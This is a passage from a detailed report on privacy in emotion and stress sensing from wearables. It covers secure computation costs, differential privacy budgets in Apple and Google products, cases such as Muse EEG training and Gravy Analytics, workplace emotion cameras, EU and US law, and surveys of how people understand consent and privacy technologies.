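The fastest set-up could keep up with continuous speech, which refuted the common belief that private speech classification with neural networks was hopelessly slow. But the machines were close together with a very fast connection, and in the two-party version Alice's "device" was a server with at least 32 cores, so a phone would take much longer. The test recordings were a random third of the collection, apparently with no speakers held out from training, so accuracy may be lower for a new speaker.

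### What a prediction costs now

Few researchers have continued this line of work on emotion. *TopoCryptoEEG* (2026), which describes an encrypted login based on brain waves, cites one example, a 2023 system for diagnosing depression from encrypted EEG. No measurements from 2025 or 2026 seem to give the time, traffic and energy needed for a private prediction of emotion or stress. The best recent evidence comes from work on heartbeat data.

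In *MOZAIK*, Van Kenhove, Pohle and colleagues (2026) built a complete system that collects ECG data from a wearable, stores them in encrypted form, and sorts heartbeats into five classes. They aimed to classify one heartbeat every ten seconds and return each result within ten seconds. They compared three servers working on shares with one server using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

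| | Unprotected | Three servers | Homomorphic encryption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Time to run the model | 0.0006 s | 0.15 s | 40 s |
| Time from request to result | Not given | 1.1 s | 41 s |
| Data sent by the device | 1.5 kilobytes | 1.5 kilobytes | About 60 megabytes |
| Keys per user | None | 16 bytes | About 28 gigabytes |

The accuracy is less impressive than it looks, since 83% of the heartbeats were normal. The overhead figures matter more. With three servers, the wearable only encrypts its reading in the ordinary way. The servers decrypt it jointly, so the reading appears only as shares split among them. The wearable therefore does about the same work as for any secure upload and should use a similar amount of battery. However, Van Kenhove and colleagues simulated the wearable on a server and didn't measure energy.

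With homomorphic encryption, a device that sent one heartbeat every ten seconds would upload more than 500 gigabytes a day. Packing 256 heartbeats into each message would reduce this to about two gigabytes, but the device would have to hold the first heartbeat in each message for about 43 minutes before sending it.

Simpler models run much faster. *Privacy-Preserving Edge Computing from Pairing-Based Inner Product Functional Encryption* (2025) used a related method in which a special key reveals only the model's score. With linear models on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, encrypting and classifying a heartbeat took 1.3 seconds in total, and an EEG sample took 1.9 seconds. In *Privacy-Preserving Covert Communication Using Encrypted Wearable Gesture Recognition* (2026), homomorphic encryption took only 46 milliseconds per gesture on a small computer for AI applications.

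Bigger models take much longer. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026), one encrypted prediction by a model of DNA took 1.86 hours on a data-centre GPU. Adding parties also slows the computation. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports at least 0.47 seconds for a small image-style neural network with two parties and 1.8 seconds with four, excluding network delay.

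### How often a watch needs an answer

A stress app doesn't need a prediction every ten seconds. The EmoPhone study asked students for ten ratings a day, and its shortest sensor windows lasted 15 minutes. A delay of one second, or even 41 seconds, would hardly matter to someone who gets a stress reading every 15 minutes.

The cost to the company matters more than the delay. MOZAIK's three servers, each with four processor cores, could handle 13.8 heartbeats a second while returning every result within ten seconds. The table shows how many of these three-server sets a company would need for a million users if their requests were spread evenly over the day.

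| Predictions per user | Predictions per second | Sets of three servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten a day | 116 | 9 |
| Every 15 minutes | 1,111 | About 80 |
| Every minute | 16,667 | About 1,200 |
| Every ten seconds | 100,000 | About 7,200 |

For a company with a million customers, 80 sets of servers would be a modest expense, but 7,200 would not. The company would need more servers if its emotion model had more layers or if the servers were in different cities. Without secure computation, a laptop's graphics chip classified 10,000 heartbeats in 0.005 seconds, so that chip alone could handle the workload in the last row of the table.

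Running the model on the watch or phone would also hide heartbeats from the company, with less overhead. Van Kenhove and colleagues point out that wearables have little storage and computing power, but MOZAIK's model takes up only about 70 kilobytes, so it should fit on most of them. Their more convincing reason against it is that the model's owner may not want to hand it over. In cases like this, the cryptography mainly protects the company's model, since the user's data could have stayed on the device anyway. Private inference makes more sense for models too large for a phone, but those also need the most computation to run privately.

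### Whom to trust instead

With three servers, a person has to trust that no two of them will collude. Homomorphic encryption needs only one server, which never holds the key, so the person has to trust only the encryption and the software on their own device. But the server could return a wrong answer, and preventing that requires computationally demanding proofs. Homomorphic encryption also works better for averages than for comparisons. In *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring* (2026), averages calculated on encrypted ECG data agreed 99% with those calculated on unencrypted data, but minimum and maximum values agreed only about 94%.

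Trusted hardware is the fastest option. A processor decrypts the data inside a protected area that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read, then computes there at nearly normal speed. Bittner and colleagues mention a system that used Intel's version to classify speech in real time. The person has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody finds a flaw in the protection.

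### What the guarantee leaves out

Secure computation hides the inputs but reveals the output to whoever is meant to get it. Bittner and colleagues note that the emotion label could go to Alice, Bob or someone else, such as a healthcare provider. If Bob is Alice's employer and receives the label "angry", he learns how she feels even though the protocol kept her voice private. MOZAIK avoids this by encrypting the result with the user's own key.

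In Bittner and colleagues' three-server version, any two servers that collude can combine their shares and recover the 40 numbers that describe Alice's voice. Three servers that one company rents and controls therefore offer little protection from that company. Independent operators would be better, but Van Kenhove and colleagues warn that the operators would have to agree on legal terms and trust one another. Anyone who obtained the shares from two operators, by court order or theft, could also recover the numbers.

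The servers also can't tell whether an input is true. If Ben enters 60 instead of 3, the total becomes 72, and his shares look as random as everyone else's. Protection against rule-breaking parties ensures that they calculate correctly with the numbers they receive. The servers could check that each score lies between 0 and 10, which would require more comparisons, but Ben could still enter 10 instead of 3. Rajabi and Toorani say that their system doesn't protect against dishonest participants or against inferences from the finished model.

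Even when everyone is honest, the results of secure computations can reveal one person's data. Suppose a manager receives the total stress score of a team of ten, which is 52. Anna then leaves the study, and the next total, for the other nine, is 45. If nobody else's score has changed, the manager can work out that Anna's was 7, although both calculations were secure. Requiring every group to have at least nine members wouldn't prevent this, because both groups meet that requirement.

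In federated learning, the model changes between rounds, so subtracting one round's total from another's gives only a rough estimate of one person's update. But even a single total can expose someone. For example, if only one person in a group uses a certain app, the part of the total update that concerns this app may come from that person alone. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a method that stops the server from unmasking any number in the total to which too few people contributed.

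The usual way to address the subtraction problem is to add noise before anyone sees the total. In *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026), the server recovers the exact sum and then adds the noise, so participants have to trust it. Alternatively, each phone can add a little noise before applying its masks. For stress ratings from 0 to 10 and a privacy budget of 1, the total needs noise with a standard deviation of about 14. With 10,000 phones, each adds noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.14. That would hardly disguise a single rating, but the server can recover only the sum, and the average is as accurate as with a trusted server. If a third of the phones might drop out or omit their noise, the others can compensate by raising theirs to about 0.17 each.

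Adding noise would make the manager's report on ten people too inaccurate to use, though. The same budget would hide Anna's 7 well, since the difference between two noisy totals would have a standard deviation of about 20, but the team's average would typically be off by 1.4 points on a ten-point scale.

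## What deployed products, workplaces and laws show

Federated learning, differential privacy and secure computation protect people only if whoever holds the data chooses to use them. In the best-documented recent cases, a headband maker, a data broker and an employer each stored detailed recordings centrally and at most removed the names. Apple and Google use these technologies on a very large scale, but mainly to study typing, app use and visits to places.

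### Brain recordings from sleep headbands

The Canadian company Interaxon makes Muse, a headband that records EEG while people sleep or meditate. In November 2026, the journal *Science* reported that Interaxon had trained a brain foundation model on about 50,000 hours of customers' recordings, or some 6,000 nights, without explicitly telling them. *Muse sleep band users weren't told their brain data was training AI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that the company's chief marketing officer, Nadia Kumentas, agreed that users should be explicitly informed. The company then changed its privacy policy to disclose that it trains machine-learning models on de-identified data.

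Interaxon removed names and email addresses before training, but it is unclear how much protection this gives. Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026) mentions a Korean study that identified 17 people from their resting EEG with 88.4% accuracy, but notes that Muse has fewer electrodes than clinical equipment. In Tai's audit of EEG embeddings, identification was much less accurate on a dataset with only two channels. But a customer who wears the headband every night gives an attacker far more data to compare than the participants in those experiments did.

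The *Science* investigation also examined the policies of 57 companies that collect brain data:

- Only six explicitly stated that they wouldn't sell it.
- More than two-thirds allowed the data to pass to a new owner if another company bought them.
- Eleven had a policy that covered only visitors to their website, and four had no policy at all.

These figures describe what customers can rely on rather than what happens to their recordings, since a company that hasn't promised not to sell data may never sell any. Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* reports that such companies have accumulated tens of millions of hours of EEG and that several are using it to develop foundation models.

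Emotiv, another maker of EEG headsets, lists EEG as an example of "non-identifiable information" in its *Privacy Policy*. Neurable's *Privacy Policy* allows the company, which makes EEG headphones, to share de-identified data with third parties for its business purposes. If EEG can identify people, as the attack experiments suggest, removing the account details doesn't make it non-identifiable.

Federated learning could have kept the Muse recordings on customers' phones, but Interaxon would still have needed to tell customers what it was training. A company can also collect this kind of data through formal research. According to MIT News, Beacon Biosignals' medical sleep headband has been part of more than 40 clinical trials, and the company is building its own foundation model of the brain. Trial participants normally sign a consent form, but the form may not mention AI training.

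### Meta's application for all-day listening

In July 2026, the US patent office published an application from Meta for a device that would listen to its owner throughout the day and estimate their emotions. The Hacker News (2026) gives its number as US 2026/0182881, which is the number of a published application, although The Next Web's *Meta patented an AI system that listens to your voice all day* (2026) describes it as a granted patent. Meta has not announced such a product, and a spokesperson told the news site 404 Media that its patents describe concepts that "may or may not be implemented".

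The device could be a phone, a watch, headphones, smart glasses or a speaker at home. It would transcribe speech and analyse the words and how the person said them, including sighs and laughter. Each estimate would come with a time, a location and the words it was based on. The system could also use pupil size, blinking, screen time and the posts a person views, then summarise their moods over a day or a month. Some versions would analyse the data on the device, while others would keep logs on a server.

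The application's three independent claims concern emotional analysis, and coaching appears only in claims that depend on them. If the patent office grants the patent in this form, it will cover emotional analysis whether or not the user is exercising. News reports often presented the idea as a fitness coach because part of the application describes one.

Amazon's Halo wristband, launched in 2020, had a feature called Tone that estimated how its owner sounded to other people. According to The Hacker News, the owner's phone analysed the voice samples and then deleted them, without sending them to the cloud. Halo is therefore evidence that a company can sell emotion estimates without collecting the recordings. Amazon left the microphone out of the next model in 2021 and ended the product line in 2023, but it never gave privacy as the reason for either decision.

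Other companies have explored the idea. The Irish Times (2026) mentions patent filings by Microsoft on body language in meetings, Amazon on emotion in voices and Nvidia on emotion in audio. The companies want to protect these ideas but may not build them. The Bridge Chronicle's *Meta Is Building an AI Pendant That Listens to Your Day* is stronger evidence of Meta's intentions because it reports on an internal memo about testing a pendant that continuously records conversations. At least one released product already uses language models with wearable data. It is a sleep and fitness coach that Google introduced in *Fitbit's personal health coach in public preview is here*.

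### Location data sold and then stolen

Gravy Analytics is an American data broker that bought phone location data from other suppliers and resold it. In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the company and its subsidiary Venntel of unlawfully selling sensitive location data. Gravy claimed to process more than 17 billion location signals from around a billion devices every day.

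That is an average of 17 signals per device per day. A few location points can single someone out, so one day of signals was probably enough to distinguish many of the devices. According to the FTC's complaint, the data were not anonymised and could identify people.

Gravy also sold inferences. The FTC alleged that it drew virtual boundaries around places and sold lists of people who had attended events related to medical conditions or visited places of worship. It allegedly also sold characteristics inferred from people's movements, such as their health decisions, political activities and religious views. Such inferences can be made from location data and a map, without machine learning. The FTC also alleged that Gravy kept using the data after learning that people hadn't given informed consent.

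Knobloch's *Gravy Analytics* reports that the company detected an intruder in its cloud storage on 4 January 2025, before the settlement was final. The intruder had used a "misappropriated key", according to Biometric Update's *Breach exposes privacy risk from de-anonymization of location data*. Gravy's parent company, Unacast, confirmed the theft to Norway's data protection authority but, according to The Record, didn't know how many files the hacker had obtained. Fordham University puts the number of exposed locations at over 30 million, including some from users of apps such as Tinder and Candy Crush.

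The FTC (2025) made its order final days after news of the theft. It bans the two companies from selling, disclosing or using sensitive location data, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement. They must also delete their historic location data unless people consented to its use or the companies de-identify it or make it non-sensitive. The order can't remove the copies the hacker took. If Gravy had sold only noisy counts of visitors, its customers would have learned much less about individuals, but the hacker would still have found the original records in its storage.

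### Thirty months of office cameras

The most detailed account of emotion monitoring at work comes from a Chinese technology company. The 2026 version of Sun's *WELD* describes how four ceiling cameras filmed an open-plan office with about 60 desks from November 2021 to May 2024. Software found each face, matched it to an employee and estimated the probability of each of seven expressions, such as happy, sad and angry. It did this at most once every ten seconds per person. The company collected 733,780 sets of probabilities from 49 people.

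The company was running the cameras as a wellbeing programme before the research began. It notified staff in writing when it hired them and again each year, and offered an opt-out. Staff had to sign a consent form to take part in the study, but not to keep their jobs. However, the notice also allowed the company to use the data for internal management. Sun acknowledges that staff may not feel free to refuse an employer.

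The software systematically overestimated anger. It gave "angry" an average probability of 0.194 overall and 0.36 for one person. Sun found that the people with the highest scores tended to have downturned mouths or thick eyebrows. Adjusting the software to match 1,000 images labelled by trained raters cut the average to 0.061. A manager who used the original scores might have mistaken the shape of some employees' faces for anger, which could have harmed those employees.

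Such data can also be misread when it is used to predict who will leave the company. A model using people's expressions from their first 30 days reached an AUROC of 0.79, but the score dropped to 0.52, close to guessing, when Sun used a method that accounts for how long each person had been in the data. Sun recommends reporting both figures, because the first alone overstates how well the cameras can predict resignations.

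Sun's paper gives conflicting accounts of what was released. One part describes a public dataset of hourly averages, in which random codes replace the names. According to another, the public can get only a sample of five people over 14 days, and the full release is available only to reviewers and approved researchers. The full release also contains 725,676 separate measurements with times rounded to the hour, which are much more detailed than hourly averages. The video and face data stay with the company.

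Sun reports two tests of whether someone could identify the employees. The first checks k-anonymity, which requires each record to match those of at least *k* − 1 other people on the details an attacker might know. Sun grouped the records by code, month, hour of the day and whether the day was a weekday. The smallest group size was 8 and the median was 91.

These numbers can't refer to people, because the median is larger than the staff of 49. Each group includes the person's code, so it contains several records of one employee. A group of 8 means that the software measured one person's face eight times in such a slot, not that the person could be any of eight colleagues.

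The second test simulated an attacker who knew when a certain employee was present and had the whole group's average mood for each day. The attacker identified the right person in 6.4% of 10,000 attempts. Sun calls this indistinguishable from chance, which the paper gives as 5 in 49, or 10.2%. But a single guess among 49 people would be right only 2% of the time, and the paper doesn't explain why its figure is five times that. The attack succeeded about three times as often as a single guess would. If 10.2% is the correct figure for chance, the attack did clearly worse than chance, which would suggest that the attack was poor rather than that the data was safe.

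A more obvious attack would use the individual records. If a colleague knows that Wei was on leave in early March, was ill for a week in June and left in October, they could look for the code whose records have gaps at those times. The codes stay the same for the whole 30 months, so all of Wei's gaps appear under one code, and building entry logs would make the match easier. Three people account for 52% of the records, so anyone who remembers who was always at their desk could start by matching those three.

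The employer already holds the data, so it doesn't need an attack to get them. It keeps the video for 30 days and the face images and identity data for 90 days, and it can keep the individual emotion estimates for up to five years after the project ends. Researchers who receive the data must agree not to use them in decisions about anyone's job, but the audit doesn't test what managers could look up or whether they did so. Even a perfect result in either test would not have protected staff from their employer.

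### Where the three technologies already run

Apple and Google have published enough about some of their systems for readers to compare the privacy guarantees. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* describes noise that the phone adds before it sends a report. *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay et al., 2020) describes noise that Google added to statistics about where people went during the pandemic. Google released similar statistics about searches for symptoms. Google's keyboard, Gboard, combines differential privacy with federated learning, and *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) gives the details for Spanish.

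| System | What it measures | Privacy budget | What the budget covers | When it renews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple, emoji | Which emoji people use | 4 | One person's report for a day | Daily |
| Apple, health | Which types of health data people edit | 2 | One person's report for a day | Daily |
| Google, mobility | Visits to kinds of places, time at home | 2.64 | One person's day | Daily |
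| Google, symptoms | Searches for symptoms | 1.68 | One person's day | Daily |
| Google, Spanish keyboard | Next word typed | About 8.9 | All of a device's contributions to one model | With each new model |

Apple's daily budgets are lower than the keyboard's, but they cover much less, because each applies to a single day and then renews. With a budget of 2, an attacker who starts 50% sure can become at most 88% sure about one day's report. If someone's habits stay the same and they send a report every day, the budgets add up to 730 over a year under basic composition. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (Tang and colleagues, 2017), which examined Apple's code, criticised this daily renewal and found that the total could reach 16 a day. Apple removes identifiers from the reports, which makes it harder to connect one day with the next, but this protection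 isn't part of the mathematical guarantee.

The keyboard's budget of 8.9 also allows a large increase in certainty, but it covers everything a device contributed to the model. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended the method to more than 20 keyboard models. The models' guarantees correspond to budgets of roughly 4 to 16, with a delta of one in ten billion. Only two of the models also used secure aggregation. For the others, users had to trust Google not to examine individual updates.

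Apple and Google have also split data between servers, as in the example of the three stress ratings. During the pandemic, phones that warned people about contact with infected users could send statistics as two shares, one to a server run by the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group and the other to one run by the US National Cancer Institute. Neither server could read an individual phone's statistics on its own. Mozilla later worked with the same nonprofit to collect Firefox browser statistics this way. Independent operators can therefore cooperate in practice, at least for simple counts.

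Some of these systems used data close to what passive sensing of emotion and behaviour collects. The mobility reports used locations that phones had recorded automatically, and the symptom statistics included searches for anxiety and depression. In 2020, Google also announced a Health Studies app that used federated methods to study respiratory illness, including how it related to people's movements. But none of these systems estimated an individual's mood, and Google added the noise to the mobility and symptom statistics on its own servers, where it already had the underlying records.

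Apple's overview states that its health reports contain the types of health data people edit and not the health information itself, so the reports include no sensor readings. This applies only to that programme. No public document appears to give a privacy budget or describe federated training or secure computation for the mood and stress features of watches, headbands and earbuds. Companies rarely have to publish such details, so some may use these technologies without saying so.

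Apple and Google trained their wearable foundation models conventionally on collected data, although both had the expertise to use federated training. They may have had good reasons, since federated training of a large model on watches and phones would be slow, and research is easier when scientists can inspect the data.

### European law

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Hacker News reports a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the EU, the ban would cover the WELD cameras and most of the system that the Ecuadorian university tried on its students.

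The ban depends on the type of data. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, which includes data about physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The article containing the ban doesn't repeat this condition, but the European Commission applied it to the ban in its guidelines of February 2025. The guidelines aren't binding on courts. They lead to some odd distinctions:

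| What an employer uses | Likely position under the ban |
| --- | --- |
| Cameras that label staff "angry" | Banned |
| Software that infers stress from typing rhythm | Banned |
| Software that infers mood from the wording of emails | Not covered, because text isn't biometric data |
| A wristband that detects a driver's fatigue | Not covered, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state |
| A wristband that looks for burnout among staff | Banned, since general wellbeing isn't a medical or safety reason |

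The third row matters because words often reveal more than sensor data. The ban stops an employer from inferring sadness from how someone types, but not from asking a language model what their messages suggest about their mood. Location and screen time are harder to classify. They describe behaviour, but the guidelines don't make clear whether a record of someone's movements between places is biometric data.

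The ban doesn't cover watches and apps that people buy for themselves. A separate rule, due to apply from August 2026, requires those who use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it. The Act also classes emotion recognition outside the banned areas as high-risk, which brings further duties that don't apply yet.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers more situations. It prohibits the use of health data, including data that reveal something about a person's physical or mental health, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted health data and other sensitive categories broadly. In 2022, it ruled that they include sensitive facts that someone could deduce from other data. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct. In 2024, it treated online orders for pharmacy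 medicines as health data even though the buyer might have ordered them for someone else.

By this reasoning, a company that labels a customer "probably depressed" from their step count is processing health data, even if the label is wrong. This matters for passive sensing because most people flagged by current depression models are healthy. The step count itself probably becomes health data when a company uses it to draw conclusions about health, but a plain total on a fitness app may not qualify.

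Consent is also a weaker basis at work. European regulators generally doubt that employees can consent freely, since refusing may have consequences. An annual consent form like the one in the WELD study would therefore be unlikely to satisfy them, even without the ban on emotion recognition.

### American law

Whether HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, protects data depends on who holds it. The law applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and companies that work for them. It protects a heart rate recorded by a hospital, but usually not one recorded by a watch that someone bought in a shop. If the owner sends the watch data to a doctor, HIPAA protects the doctor's copy but not the manufacturer's.

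The FTC covers part of this gap. It can act against unfair or deceptive practices, as it did against Gravy Analytics, and its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps to report breaches, including disclosures that users didn't authorise. But the FTC usually acts after the fact. In 2025, three US senators asked it to investigate how neurotechnology companies handle brain data, according to ZME Science. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), a law firm advisory, both federal and state law still have gaps.

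Several states have passed their own laws, which differ in what they protect:

| State law | What it protects | An important limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Health data, including health inferences from other data | Doesn't cover people in their role as employees |
| Colorado's 2024 amendment | Neural data, as a kind of biological data | Only if used, or meant to be used, for identification |
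| California's 2024 amendment | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system | Excludes what companies infer from non-neural data |
| Connecticut's 2025 amendment | Measurements of the central nervous system | Excludes the peripheral nervous system |

Washington's law fits passive sensing best because it explicitly covers inferences made with machine learning. A company needs consent to collect health data beyond what its service requires, and a separate signed authorisation to sell such data. Residents can sue under the state's consumer protection law.

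The neural data laws are narrower than they sound. Colorado's condition about identification could exclude a company that uses EEG to study sleep and never tries to recognise anyone. Interaxon describes its use of de-identified data this way. California's law has no such condition, and it might even cover skin conductance, since sweating depends on the peripheral nervous system. But it doesn't cover a mood estimate based on location and typing, even though it makes little difference to the person concerned whether a company inferred their anxiety from their brain or from their phone.

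No US federal law bans emotion recognition at work the way the AI Act does. Disability law restricts medical examinations of employees, which could include monitoring with some wearables, and California's privacy law gives employees rights over their data. Elsewhere, an employer is often largely free to monitor staff as long as it tells them.

### Whether privacy technology changes the legal position

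None of the three technologies exempts a system from the EU's ban on emotion recognition, because the ban depends on what the system does, not where it stores data. If an employee's watch classifies them as "stressed" and sends only that word to the employer, the employer is still using AI to infer emotions from biometric data at work. Encrypting the heart-rate data or training the model through federated learning wouldn't change this.

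Privacy technologies can affect whether the GDPR applies, because it doesn't cover anonymous information. Information is anonymous if nobody could identify a person from it by means they are reasonably likely to use. A yearly average over 10,000 people, with enough noise to protect each of them, has a good chance of qualifying. A model update from a single phone probably doesn't qualify, given how much attackers have recovered from such updates. Even when the result is anonymous, the company needs a legal basis for processing the personal data used to produce it.

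A trained model may also count as personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, rejected the idea that a model is always anonymous because it contains only numbers. A developer who claims a model is anonymous has to show that the chance of extracting someone's data is insignificant. The board accepts differential privacy as useful evidence but sets no privacy budget below which a model automatically counts as anonymous. A developer who relies on a record-level guarantee would have to explain why it protects people who contributed thousands of records.

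It is less clear whether secret shares are personal data. In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that data without names may be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. A company running a server that holds one of three random shares could argue that it is such a recipient. That argument would be much weaker if the same company ran all three servers. Either way, the company that designed the system would remain responsible for the data as a whole.

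American law also exempts de-identified data, but on different terms. Under HIPAA, data counts as de-identified if 18 listed kinds of identifier are removed or an expert judges the risk of re-identification to be very small. Differential privacy can support such a judgment, though the law doesn't require it. Under Washington's law, the data must not be reasonably linkable to a person or their device, and the company must publicly promise not to try to re-identify anyone. Removing names and email addresses from a year of brain recordings may not meet that standard.

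## What surveys show about the people being sensed

Privacy law and research ethics rely on consent, which assumes that people know what they are agreeing to. Surveys suggest that people judge sensing largely by who receives the data and what they get in return. They are much worse at judging what a sensor can reveal or whom a privacy technology protects them from.

### Students who released a month of their data

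*Understanding Privacy Risks and Perceived Benefits in Open Dataset Collection* (Lee, Kang and Lee, 2022) reports a four-week study of 100 South Korean university students. The students wore a Fitbit and a chest strap, ran a sensing app on their phones and answered questions about their mood and stress throughout the day. They knew the researchers planned to publish the data without names. Before and after the four weeks, they rated how they felt about releasing each type of data, from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive).

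| Type of data | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log of text messages | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Log of calls | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| App use | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Location | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Depression questionnaire | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Sleep | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Heart rate | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Steps | 4.8 | 5.1 |

The students were most uneasy about records of their contact with other people, although the app encrypted the phone numbers in their call and message histories and stored no content. They were more comfortable sharing their answers to a depression questionnaire than a log of their texts. Heart rate and step counts seemed harmless to them, but models have inferred sex from the pulse and diabetes from step counts. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to what each sensor reveals, though they may reliably indicate what would embarrass a student if a classmate saw it.

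Lee and colleagues also interviewed 26 of the students. Some had worked out for themselves what the data could show. One visited his girlfriend every week and realised that his location and heart rate together would reveal more than either alone. Another had few calls to log and didn't want to look like a loner. A third, who had symptoms of depression, thought someone close to him would recognise him even without his name.

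The students received about $85, and payment was their main reason for taking part. They rated it 5.7 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for contributing to science. Some also wanted to try a smartwatch or learn about their own habits. The students rated the importance of protecting personal data at 6.4, yet 85 of the 100 chose to release all their data. The other 15 withheld some data, and more than half of them withheld their location. When Lee and colleagues later offered these 15 about $8 to release the rest, only three were willing.

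One explanation is that having a choice made people feel safer than they were. One student said they released all their data because the option to withhold it had made them trust the researchers. Many participants also trusted the university, and some felt part of its research community.

The 85% figure is weak evidence about the general public, because people who dislike sensing were unlikely to sign up. Bemmann (2024) reports in *Privacy Preserving User Quantification with Smartphone Sensing* that privacy concerns have led to much lower consent rates in phone-sensing studies than in traditional ones. Bemmann also found that giving people control over their data directly reduced their concerns, whereas telling them more about it at first increased their concerns unless the information was comprehensive. Companies that want to reassure customers therefore have a reason to offer more privacy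 controls while explaining less about the data.

### When people accept an inference

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States what a language model could infer from their own chat histories, and asked about these inferences instead of the raw data. Each person rated about 12 inferences. Participants had picked half of these themselves, and the system added others that it classified as especially sensitive.

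People were generally more curious than upset, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. Still, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them than with those they expected. Average comfort was 1.7 for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, 3.2 for those that were intrusive but expected, and 4.8 for those that were neither.

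Comfort also varied with who would use the inference and for what purpose. It averaged 3.8 for the AI platform improving its conversations, 2.6 for advertisers choosing adverts, and 2.3 for outside tools acting on the user's behalf. Each question paired one recipient with one purpose, so the ratings can't show which mattered more.

The participants wanted to see which messages an inference came from and to correct it if it was wrong. Some were content for the platform to keep accurate but private inferences as long as nobody else received them. They also wanted inferences about temporary circumstances to expire. Many objected when the system treated a task as a fact about them. For example, one had brainstormed ideas for an acting class and didn't want the system to record acting as an interest.

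The preference about recipients probably applies to sensor data too, since surveys on health data have found a similar preference. The controls would be harder to provide. A chat user can find the sentence behind an inference and reply that they asked about it only once, but someone whose watch labels them "stressed" can't check the label against 15 minutes of pulse readings, let alone an embedding. Sensor inferences may also surprise people more, because they never typed anything.

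Monteiro and colleagues had a small sample, mostly people who use AI every day, and didn't ask about employers or insurers. Curiosity may also be less common elsewhere. In the much larger PRIVA-SEE experiment, *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, people became less comfortable sharing data after seeing the inferences.

### Whom people think the technology protects them from

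Differential privacy protects people from different parties depending on where the noise is added. *Models Matter* (Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of explaining this in interviews and then in a survey of 698 people. In its example, a non-profit collects medical histories for research. The table shows who could still learn a person's history.

| Possible recipient | Noise added before collection | Noise added by the organisation |
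| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone who hacks the organisation | No | Yes |
| Police with a court order | No | Yes |
| An employee of the organisation | No | Yes |
| Another organisation that receives the data | No | Yes |
| A reader of the published charts | No | No |

These answers assume a small privacy budget. With a budget as large as some real products use, each "no" would be less certain.

Earlier research found that ordinary descriptions of differential privacy gave people wrong expectations, partly because many omitted where the noise is added. Smart and colleagues found promising evidence that a label like the one on food packaging helps people work out who can still see their data. But people felt less sure they understood the protection if nobody explained how it worked. Many compared it to encryption, which is misleading because someone with the key can reverse encryption, but nobody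 can simply subtract unknown noise.

Federated learning is even harder to explain. Xian, Lee-Kan and colleagues (2025), in *User-Centric Textual Descriptions of Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Ad Tracking and Analytics*, gave 306 American adults a description of a fictional social media platform and asked true-or-false questions about who could see its users' data. The descriptions covered several privacy technologies without naming them. Only 13% of those who read about federated learning could then pick its name from a list, compared with 40–53% for differential privacy on the device. Terms such as "machine learning" and "adding noise" confused some people. An extra sentence about what the technology meant for their privacy improved understanding only slightly.

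The answer key itself overstated the privacy that federated learning provides. Xian and colleagues marked respondents correct if they said that a platform employee could not see a user's exact data. But researchers have recovered exact readings from model updates under some conditions, so a respondent who suspected this would have lost a point for a correct answer. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), an overview of the field, had already raised the possibility that the method gives users "a false sense of privacy".

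### Whether an explanation changes the decision

Explaining differential privacy can affect people's willingness to share data. *Using Illustrations to Communicate Differential Privacy Trust Models* (2022) reports surveys in which average willingness was 5.06 when the noise protected people even from the data collector, and 4.44 when they had to trust the collector with their true data. That gap was larger than the one between uses for the public good (5.05) and commercial uses (4.60). People can therefore respond sensibly to the difference between the two designs once someone explains it.

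Some people don't believe explanations of how their data will be protected. *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (2020) reports an experiment in which about 48% of people who read a description of differential privacy agreed to share highly sensitive information. The protection was mentioned as a reason by 82 of the 133 who agreed, while 47 of the 142 who refused distrusted it.

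No study seems to have tested whether explaining federated learning makes people more willing to share their data. Xian and colleagues measured people's understanding and their confidence in deciding whether to use the platform, but not their willingness to share.

A promise of privacy can also reassure people who have no way to check it. Wang and Dubey (2024), in *The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private Health Data*, asked 494 people in the United States whether they would donate their medical record to help develop a treatment. When no protection was mentioned, 89% were willing to give it to a non-profit. For companies, a stated guarantee, such as anonymisation or deletion after a fixed time, raised people's expectations of privacy from about 50% to nearly the level for non-profits. Adding that experts or donors could audit the system made little difference.

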